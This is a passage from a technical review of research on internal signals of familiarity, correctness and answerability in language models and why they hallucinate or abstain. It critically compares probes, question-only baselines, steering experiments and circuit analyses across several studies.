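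*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the same caution about its own result. It studies models that run the same layers several times, and predicts, before a reply states its answer, whether that answer will be correct. Six features of the question plus the model's token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.681. Adding the activations raised this by about 0.05.

The study also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. A probe picked out the right attempt in 71% of 237 pairs, but a classifier that used only word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did so in 76%. The probe apparently detected something already visible in the text.

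### Familiar names and unreliable answers

In the study that tested famous, obscure and invented Polish names, Brzezinka measured familiarity and reliability on the same athletes. One of the two training-free measures of familiarity is the inverse participation ratio, which describes how concentrated the activity is in one layer's neurons. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²  and  IPR = Σ pᵢ²

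The effective number of active neurons is 1/IPR. If four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, pᵢ is 1/4 for each active neuron and the IPR is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so the effective number is four. If one neuron has all the activity, the IPR is 1. The second measure is the entropy of the same values pᵢ.

The table compares the better of these two measures with the models' answers about 42 famous athletes. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and counted the athlete only if all five were right. Strict grading allowed no errors and no answers cut short by the length limit, while lenient grading allowed omissions and cut-off answers but not invented major achievements.

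| Bielik model | Famous versus invented names (AUROC) | Athletes with five right answers, strict | Athletes with five right answers, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model separated famous names from invented ones about as well as the largest, but its answers were far less reliable. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Since the questions about athletes differed only in the name, the question-only baseline used the name's length in tokens. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, so length explains little of the familiarity result.

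Brzezinka then tested whether the same measures could tell reliable from unreliable answers among the famous athletes, with inconsistent results. In the 11B model, under the lenient grading, the concentration measures reached at most 0.68, about the same as the model's uncertainty over the first word of its answer (0.70). A linear probe reached 0.93, but the unreliable group had only nine athletes. In the 1.5B model, on the most evenly divided set of labels, the probe reached 0.58, while a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 0.68. With so few names and dozens of layers to choose from, a high score can easily occur by chance. These tests also had no question-only baseline.

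Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree in meaning predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The test included obscure and invented athletes as well as famous ones, so differences in how familiar the names were could have raised the score. It therefore isn't comparable with the results for famous athletes alone.

The follow-up study, which used names from ten bands of popularity, found slightly stronger evidence that familiarity helps predict whether an answer will be right. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular. Popularity alone could explain this rise, since training data contains more text about popular people and places. But the familiarity score still improved predictions of error after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the type of name, both in Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and in Qwen3-14B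 (p < 0.001). Familiarity is still a limited guide to reliability, and methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

### ConfabQA: ignorance or the training cutoff?

A correctness probe may only be detecting dates if the test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. Kazei built the ConfabQA benchmark to avoid this. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff and 488 about later events. A model may fail the obscure questions, such as the one about the 1968 Oscars, for reasons other than the cutoff.

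Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of those about later events. It abstained 147 times, all on questions about later events. It answered every obscure question, including the 102 it got wrong. In this model, abstention seems to depend on date cues rather than on a general lack of knowledge.

The probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens were a poor guide to whether its answer was correct. They averaged about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest. When the model wrongly named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as the chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, its tokens had an average probability of about 0.95.

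Kazei trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt and compared the best layer with four classifiers that had no access to the model:

- one based on the frequencies of words and word pairs in the question
- one based on simple features such as length, the year mentioned and the number of capitalised words
- the second classifier with the subject area added
- the third classifier with the question's category added (well-known, obscure or after the cutoff)

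The last comparison is demanding because the category includes a human judgement of how hard the question is. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B, using the strongest of the four classifiers in each row.

| What the probe predicts | Always guessing the commoner label | Best question-only classifier | Probe | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
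| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Abstention or wrong answer, all | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Abstention or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

For questions from before the cutoff, the correctness probe beats guessing by 32 points but beats the best question-only classifier by only 3. The probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points across test splits, so none of the correctness gains over question-only classifiers is clearly different from zero in this analysis. The gains for abstention are about four times the variation. They also hold for questions about events after the cutoff, where the cutoff alone can't separate abstentions from wrong answers.

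The contrast between correctness and abstention is less certain than it looks in the table. In the main analysis, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded them with web search, the abstention probe's gain over the word-frequency classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's gain rose from 6.0 to 9.8, making it the larger of the two. This comparison doesn't replace the table because it leaves out the question's category, the strongest competing predictor of correctness. But it shows how much the result depends on the grader and the baseline. An automated audit of 400 questions about later events also flagged 22 for a wrong answer in the key or a false premise, and 43 as ambiguous.

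Kazei repeated the test on two other small models. Adding the activations made the classifier 16.3 points better at telling coming abstentions from wrong answers on Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 points better on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between test splits. Llama abstained on 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, so a classifier that could recognise such questions was already nearly perfect. On two other sets of questions, where dates were less of a clue, Llama's activations added 18 and 25 points, so the small gain on the first set doesn't mean that Llama lacks a signal.

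### What the abstention direction changes

Pushing Qwen3-1.7B towards abstention mostly changed only how its wrong answers began. Kazei also tested questions that the model had answered correctly or abstained on, and tried pushing in the opposite direction. Each push added a vector once to the activation at the last token of the prompt, just after the final layer. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind on Qwen3-1.7B, with the size of the push given as a multiple of the activation's average length.

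| Reply without a push | Push towards abstention (0.9×) | Push away from abstention (0.3×) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% open like an abstention, 30% abstain | 3% open like an abstention, none abstain |
| Abstention | All still abstain | 40% still abstain, 53% give a wrong answer |
| Correct answer | 63% open like an abstention, 57% are still correct | All still correct |

A push towards abstention can change how a model's reply opens without stopping it from giving a wrong answer. The film *Emilia Perez* was directed by Jacques Audiard, but when asked who directed it, the model named Luis Llosa without the push. With the push, it began its reply with "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

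Forcing the model to begin its reply with "As", instead of pushing it along the direction, led it to abstain on 37% of the wrong-answer questions. Forcing "No" led it to abstain on 27%. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply begins, while whether the fact is present determines what follows.

However, the experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because after the final layer the activation at this position affects only the choice of the first token. Later tokens draw on activations from earlier layers, which the push didn't change. Once the push and the forced word produce the same first token, the rest of the reply has to be the same. Similarly, the opposite push leaves correct answers intact largely because they didn't begin like abstentions. The experiment therefore shows what this late direction does, but not whether a direction in an earlier layer marks missing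 knowledge.

Gemma 2 2B is more informative because Kazei intervened at layer 19 of 26, leaving several layers to process the change. Pushing the activation by about 0.3 and 0.9 times its length turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in random directions. Pushing the opposite way left at least 26 of 30 abstentions in place. In Qwen, by contrast, it was easier to turn abstentions into wrong answers than the reverse. Neither model showed the easy conversion in both directions that a simple shared mechanism would predict.

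Kazei found no comparable effect for correctness. Steering Qwen3-1.7B at layer 18 along the direction that best predicts correctness turned 17% of wrong answers into correct ones at the largest strength, whether the steering went forwards or backwards. Across all strengths, the changes came from only 10 of the 30 questions, and the model was already close to the right answer on these. Steering along this direction therefore doesn't supply missing facts.

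### Correctness signals that transfer between datasets

How much a correctness probe improves on a question-only classifier varies by model. Kazei tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B on PopQA, which asks about facts from Wikidata, and on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Llama's activations added 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

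Most of the signal in Llama's correctness probe separates right answers from wrong ones among questions the model tries to answer. Llama abstains often, so the probe might only have been predicting abstentions, but the gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points with abstentions removed.

Kazei also checked whether the signal transferred between datasets, by training probes on one of the three and testing them on another. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than that guess on average. Kazei suggests that this is because Llama's training includes a stage that teaches the model to abstain on questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The technical reports on Qwen and Gemma describe no such stage. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with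 and without the stage.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six larger models, including two from the Qwen family, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found wider transfer. For each model, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations before correct and incorrect answers to TriviaQA questions, then used this direction to predict correctness on other datasets. Their question-only classifiers used numerical representations of the question's text from an OpenAI model.

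On TriviaQA, one of these classifiers slightly outperformed the activations. On new datasets, the activations beat every baseline, including the confidence the models stated when asked. They led the best baseline by 5 to 18 AUROC points on which country a city is in, 10 to 22 on the birth years of notable people and 4 to 15 on Olympic medals. No method predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Among models that sometimes replied "I don't know" without being told to, that reply was also more common when the score on the correctness direction was low.

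These results show that the activations contain model-specific information that helps predict whether its answers will be right, but this information may only be familiarity with the name. Knowing whether a model recognises Hungerford helps predict whether it knows which country Hungerford is in, and a classifier trained on the text of trivia questions has little way to tell whether the model recognises the name. A familiarity signal could therefore beat the question-only classifiers and transfer to new datasets without indicating whether the model had recalled the particular fact. It would also be of little use for word problems, where the difficulty is in the reasoning. A better test would ask several questions about each familiar name, including some the model can answer and some it can't.

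### Asking the model whether it can answer

A model can also assess a question directly. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, prompt it to reply only "Yes" or "No" on whether it can answer accurately. They don't let it reply, but calculate the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" from the activations at each token and layer. Their score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average:

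Internal Confidence = Σ w × P(Yes)

The sum runs over tokens and layers, and the weights w are largest near the last token and last layer. The method needs no training and takes about 0.3 seconds per question. Chen and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, on science questions from SciQ and on GSM8K. They counted a question as within the model's knowledge if the model's most probable answer was right.

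Internal Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60 for Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5 14B. The best existing measures of uncertainty, adapted to work before the model answers, averaged 0.58 to 0.60. On GSM8K with the Qwen model, Internal Confidence scored 0.67, while the best method that needed a full answer scored 0.69 and took 25 seconds. Internal Confidence was not well calibrated, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 13 to 17 percentage points.

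Chen and colleagues didn't compare the method with a question-only classifier. The method has no training stage, so it can't learn shortcuts from labelled examples, but the model could still say "No" because a question looks hard in general. Even if this doesn't inflate the score, an AUROC of 0.67 is far below the 0.95 or more that Brzezinka obtained for separating famous names from invented ones. The two tasks use different models and questions, but the gap is consistent with recognising a name being much easier than predicting whether an answer will be correct.

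### When recall produces the wrong answer

Cheang and colleagues come closest to separating recall from correctness. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences about facts from Wikidata, then divided the wrong completions by how much they depended on the subject's name. They measured this by blocking the attention from the name to the later tokens and calculating how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. For example, giving Obama's birthplace as "Chicago" is an associated hallucination, while giving Brenda Johnston's as "Portland" is an unassociated one.

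LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. They compared the probes with two other predictors, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject on Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
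|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The activations separate answers that draw on knowledge of the subject from answers that don't. They are a much weaker signal of whether the recalled information answers the question. In Mistral, the best probe for associated hallucinations reached only 0.63.

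Associated hallucinations and correct answers look alike partly because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected associated hallucinations for their dependence on the name, which correct answers share, so the two were bound to be similar on that measure. But the probes could use any other difference in the activations, and they still separated the two only weakly. Altering the activations at the name, or at the last token, also affected both in similar ways.

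The study didn't include a classifier that reads only the question. Popularity is a partial substitute because it comes from outside the model. For unassociated hallucinations, popularity alone reached 0.87, so the probes' 0.91 to 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. A question-only classifier may also benefit from the type of fact, since a model is probably worse at naming people's fathers than their countries.

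Associated hallucinations made up about 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but they were more common for popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, 1% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most popular subjects, 14% were associated and 34% were unassociated. Familiarity is therefore least useful for detecting errors about the people and places that users are most likely to ask about.

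Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to abstain on one kind of error while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it abstained on 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated hallucinations. It also abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations raised abstention on new examples of them to only 33%.

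## If the signal is there, why does the model still answer?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 argue that a model can hallucinate even when its activations contain a signal that it should abstain. They attribute the failure to the step between that signal and the decision to decline, so a model could hallucinate less even if the signal became no more accurate. Most of their evidence comes from questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information, rather than from questions about facts the model failed to learn.

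### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models show this failure clearly because they write out their working before they reply. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two of these models questions that lacked necessary information and used another language model to check whether the working mentioned the omission. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed it in 45% of cases but abstained in only 19%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed it in 53% and abstained in 21%. Both models therefore answered about 60% of the questions they had recognised as incomplete.

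A simple instruction closed most of this gap. When Gu and colleagues told the models to check for missing information first and report it, the models abstained in at least 90% of the cases where they detected a problem. They still answered about 99% of the complete questions, but their accuracy on those questions fell by about three percentage points. The models may have failed originally partly because no one had told them they could decline.

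Permission to abstain isn't always enough, however. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, told five reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a maths problem was unsolvable, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In some of the other replies, the models invented the missing condition, and in others they repeated the same doubts until they reached the 10,000-token limit. When Liu and colleagues interrupted these loops and asked for an answer, the models could abstain correctly in more than half of the cases. The models could also often explain why a problem was unanswerable, but this is weaker evidence because asking for the explanation reveals that the problem is flawed.

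Larger models have a similar imbalance. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents built on leading models of the time on tasks they should carry out and variants they should decline. No agent scored above 60% on a measure that required both. Average accuracy was 21 points higher on the tasks to carry out than on the variants to decline.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

These results come from models' behavior, but in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the failure inside ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They use the term "unsupported commitment" for answering despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable, and describe it as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

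Just before a reply begins, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come first. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). They treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

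A positive margin favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. The sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

They calculated the margin on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are ones nobody can answer, such as unsolved research problems. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require facts from several documents, one of which is left out.

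The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and benchmarks, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. For Nguyen and colleagues, the central puzzle is why a model that partly distinguishes the two kinds of question still answers the unanswerable ones.

The opposite error was just as common, though. On average across the ten models, the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B favoured abstaining on 74% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue and answering fewer than 2% of the unanswerable ones, which a general pull towards answering can't explain.

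### Splitting the margin into contributions

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final scores are sums, and so is the margin. The parts that do the adding are attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons that process each token separately). If component k adds the vector cₖ to the stream, its contribution to the margin is

vₖ = (u_answer − u_abstain) · cₖ

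where the two u vectors are the ones the model uses to score the leading answering token and the leading abstaining token. The margin is the sum of all the contributions plus a constant term. Here is an invented example with five components:

| Component | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant term | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MLP in layer 10 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Attention head in layer 14 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
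| MLP in layer 18 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| Attention head in layer 24 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| MLP in layer 26 | −2.0 | +1.5 |

The last two components push towards abstaining, but the total is still positive, so the model answers. If they had contributed −2.5 and −3.0, the total would have been −0.5 and the model would have abstained.

Nguyen and colleagues report this pattern in real models. On unanswerable questions that a model correctly declined, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then dropped sharply. On those it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too late to prevent an answer. They say that commitment builds up early, while the correction comes late and is often too weak.

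The lateness may partly come from the method, because vₖ counts only what a component adds directly to the final scores. An early component can also change what later components do, but the sum includes that effect in the later components' contributions. A signal that the question is unanswerable could therefore exist in the middle layers long before the scores of abstaining words start to rise.

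There is good evidence for such a signal. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a direction near the middle of Llama 3 8B and of Gemma 3 12B that separates questions a passage answers from questions it doesn't. Adding the direction at the strongest setting made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones. The prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate, and the researchers chose the direction for its effect on that word. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control abstention under those conditions.

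### Sorting the components with gates

To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues picked the 72 to 87 most promising ones in each model. They gave each a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice from the same point, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them all.

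A component counts as commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close it, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open it. If the gate follows the pressure, the component counts as irrelevant. The first two types form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). Quadrupling the list of candidate components in three models added at most three components to the circuit, so the short list alone doesn't explain the circuit's small size.

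Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones. In the first 70% of the layers, each model had between 1.2 and 7.3 commitment-promoting components for every abstention-promoting one. But the gap between their average positions is modest, at 2% to 14% of the model's depth in the three models with published figures.

The two names are easy to misread. Training opens or closes a gate mainly based on the difference between the component's average contribution on answerable questions and its average on unanswerable ones. The table shows four possible components. The second is from Nguyen and colleagues, and the others are invented.

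| Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Difference | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | Commitment-promoting |
| −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | Abstention-promoting |

The second component pushes towards answering on every question, yet it gets the label "abstention-promoting". The third pushes towards abstaining only when the question is unanswerable, as a good abstention signal should, but it gets the label "commitment-promoting". So the labels actually show whether a component helps or hinders the model in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

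### Removing and amplifying the components

Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the commitment-promoting components made models abstain less, the opposite of what we would expect if those components were what pushed models to answer. Removing them switched 31.7% of all test questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. In Llama 3.1 8B, 60% switched to answering and none to abstaining. The margin's AUROC also fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components from outside the circuit.

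Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive and conclude that these components keep answerable and unanswerable questions separate. The labels make the result less surprising, because if the group includes components like the third one in the table, removing the group takes away much of what made the model abstain.

Removing the abstention-promoting components also shifted models towards answering on average. They switched to answering on 17.1% of questions and to abstaining on 7.8%, while AUROC hardly changed. But Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini account for most of the average shift towards answering, and four of the ten models switched to abstaining on more questions than they switched to answering.

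Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs instead of removing them. With factors of up to 3, the labels worked as expected on average:

| Error | No change | Commitment-promoting amplified | Abstention-promoting amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines an answerable question | 32% | 21% | 42% |
| Answers an unanswerable question | 30% | 42% | 20% |

This is the best evidence that the names describe something real. It also means that either amplifying or removing the commitment-promoting components pushes models towards answering, which is hard to explain if the components simply work against each other.

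Nguyen and colleagues then tried amplification factors of 10 to 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated wrong abstentions, while amplifying the abstention-promoting ones left many unsupported answers in place. They conclude that the push to answer is inherently stronger than the push to abstain. But at a factor of 1,000, one component's output outweighs everything else in the stream and may well break the model. A broken model would usually be counted as answering, because every token except the 17 abstaining ones counts as an answer. In seven of the ten models, amplifying the abstention-promoting components 1,000 times left the rate of unsupported answers within one percentage point of where it started.

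Another problem is that these experiments read only the first token of the reply. The 97.6% agreement between the margin and the full reply applies to unaltered models. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B, the altered model could open its reply like an abstention and then answer anyway, so some of the switches may be changes only in wording.

### A classifier that reads the circuit

The circuit's components contain useful information, even if their names are imperfect. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a question is answerable from the contributions of 16 to 64 of these components. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A network given random components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. The best existing detector they tested, which uses the model's full activations, reached about 79%.

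The refusal rate on answerable questions fell from 0.320 to 0.127, while hallucinations changed much less. The table breaks down the errors by benchmark, using rates calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Benchmark | Answerable declined: margin | Answerable declined: classifier | Unanswerable answered: margin | Unanswerable answered: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 24% | 7% | 35% | 8% |
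| SQuAD 2.0 | 25% | 12% | 42% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 47% | 19% | 12% | 26% |
| Average | 32% | 13% | 30% | 24% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from correcting over-abstention, which is odd for a theory of why models answer too readily. Unsupported answers fell substantially only on KUQ, and on MuSiQue they more than doubled.

The table suggests a simpler explanation for part of the problem. The model has a usable signal but sets the threshold in the wrong place. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B's margin had an AUROC of 0.875, yet its sign was right on only 62% of questions. Moving the threshold away from zero would have fixed many of these errors, but Nguyen and colleagues don't compare their classifier with a margin adjusted this way. Similarly, Lavi and colleagues' direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions in every dataset, but the best threshold varied between datasets.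 A model with a fixed threshold would decline too often on some kinds of question and too rarely on others.

A threshold can't explain everything, because the classifier also ranked questions better than the margin did, with an average AUROC of 0.86 against 0.78. Its accuracy rose by 6.9 points on two datasets outside its training data, in a test that included two larger models.

### Is the signal about missing knowledge?

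None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model registers that it never learned a fact. KUQ uses questions that nobody knows the answer to, and the other two test whether a model can tell if the supplied text contains an answer. Nguyen and colleagues state that they don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Most of the hallucinations in the earlier studies of athletes, films and trivia were errors of this kind.

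Some of the supposed hallucinations are also debatable. In one of the two cases described in detail, the question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that they could, which seems reasonable, but KUQ lists the question as unanswerable. In the other case, a passage on a Scottish election reported that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats. When asked whose key figures had returned to parliament, Ministral 3B replied that Labour's had not. That comes close to correcting the question's false premise, but it counts as an unsupported answer.

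In the second case, the circuit's components added up to −5.22, clearly in favour of abstaining, but the full margin was +1.37. The contribution that made the model answer therefore came from outside the circuit. In general, the circuit's total has the same sign as the full margin in 88% of cases.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested more directly what answerability signals detect, using five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes trivia with philosophical, subjective and otherwise unanswerable questions. Probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87, because philosophical questions are worded differently from trivia. Nguyen and colleagues have no such comparison for KUQ, where their classifier gained the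 most.

Wagner then used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which assume something false. In this set, false premises are much harder to detect from wording alone, and a words-only classifier reached 0.59. Probes and difference-in-means directions reached 0.69 to 0.78, while classifiers based on the models' confidence in their answers scored 0.50 to 0.58. So the models have an internal signal of false premises that their confidence doesn't reflect, but it is far weaker than the SelfAware scores suggest.

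Wagner also compared the answerability signal across three groups of SelfAware questions. In Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.90 for answerable questions the model got right, 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong, and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The signal is therefore almost the same whether or not the model has the fact. The result held when Wagner trained the probe without the wrongly answered questions. Some of the similarity may again come from wording, since both answerable groups consist of trivia-style questions. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that the model ignores a signal when it makes ordinary factual errors, as it may with unanswerable questions.

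For false premises, telling the model to act on the signal doesn't work well. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the false premises in a CREPE sample. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B didn't discriminate, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. When Wagner used a probe to choose which questions got the instruction, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and only 14% of the sound questions. The activations therefore contained information that the instruction alone couldn't make the model use. The reasoning models that Gu and colleagues tested responded differently, perhaps because they had already written down what was missing.

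Editing the activations doesn't reliably make the model act on the signal either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a Qwen model on recognising hazardous cases, which is not an abstention task. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model missed 79 of 144 hazards. Steering with sparse autoencoder features corrected none of these errors. The best steering method corrected 19 and caused 4 new errors.

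### Knowledge and behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B

The forum post on Llama 3.1 8B makes the boldest claim of a gap between signal and behaviour. It describes the model's knowledge of whether a question is answerable as separable from whether the model abstains. The study used all 3,369 questions in SelfAware and recorded activations at the last token of each prompt in all 32 layers. The answerability probe reached its 97.4% balanced accuracy by about layer 15, while a probe for whether the model would correctly abstain never exceeded 74.1%.

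The study then measured how far each question lay along the difference-in-means direction for answerability, where positive values mean "answerable". A smaller language model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

| Question | Reply | Number | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Declined | 641 | +1.56 |
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |
| Unanswerable | Declined | 252 | −1.47 |
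| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |

If the model answered unanswerable questions because the signal was weak, those questions should be closer to zero than the unanswerable questions it declined. They were slightly further away, by only about a third of the spread within each group. More strikingly, the model declined 27% of the answerable questions but only 24% of the unanswerable ones.

There is a more ordinary possible explanation for this apparently complete disconnection. Wagner found that the same model got only 42% of a sample of SelfAware's answerable questions right, so it may have been right to decline many of the 641 questions because it didn't know the answers. And a model that discusses a philosophical question without settling it hasn't necessarily made anything up. Llama may decline when it lacks a fact and talk freely about open questions, in which case its behaviour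 depends on something other than the property the probe detects.

The design can't rule this out. It covers one model and doesn't check whether the answers were right. The researcher checked only 15 of the judge's labels by hand. The study also has no words-only baseline and no steering, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the answerability direction.

### Default abstention or late correction?

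Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, and recognising a name turns that default off. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested first build towards an answer, then correct towards abstaining. The order seems reversed, but the two accounts may describe different tasks. The Claude circuit responds to whether a name is familiar. A SQuAD question about Labour's key figures contains a familiar name, so a circuit like this would already have turned the default off. To abstain, the model would then need a separate check against the passage, which it can only make after processing both the passage and the question.

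The methods also differ in what they can detect. Lindsey and colleagues traced how features suppress one another, while the contributions to the margin include only direct effects on the final scores. A feature that suppresses a "can't answer" feature in an early layer would affect the margin mainly through later components. In both circuits, some components favor answering and others favor abstaining. In Claude, these were the sports features and the "can't answer" features, respectively.

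Nobody has run both methods on the same model and questions. A direct test would apply the gates to matched questions about real and invented people, without a passage. If unfamiliar names trigger a default, the running total should favour abstaining well before the last fifth of the layers. If it favours answering until that point, late correction would look like a general feature of how these models abstain.

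## Is "I don't know" produced by the same machinery as "I can't help with that"?

Four studies from 2026 compare what happens inside chat models when they decline for different reasons, and their conclusions conflict. Son and colleagues argue that abstention and safety refusal depend on a large common component. Aaliyan argues that the two don't share a dominant direction. Itai and colleagues, like Joad and colleagues, found different directions with overlapping effects. All four studies computed their directions as differences in mean activations, so the formula doesn't explain the conflict, but the choice of prompts probably explains much of it.

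### How far apart the directions are

| Study | Model | Where the cosine comes from | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Six models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Layer where the two directions agree most | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Most effective layer for each direction | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | Mean over all layers | 0.049 |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | Highest of all layers | 0.183 |
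| Aaliyan | Gemma 2 9B | Top layer for safety refusal | 0.123 |
| Aaliyan | Qwen3-8B | Top layer for safety refusal | −0.039 |

Son and colleagues wrote their prompts in groups of four that share a topic and a sentence template. In one group, a prompt asks for the phone number of an invented character, and its control asks for the number of the Library of Congress. Another prompt asks for the number of a named resident of the user's building, and its control asks for the number of the building's management office. The model should answer both controls.

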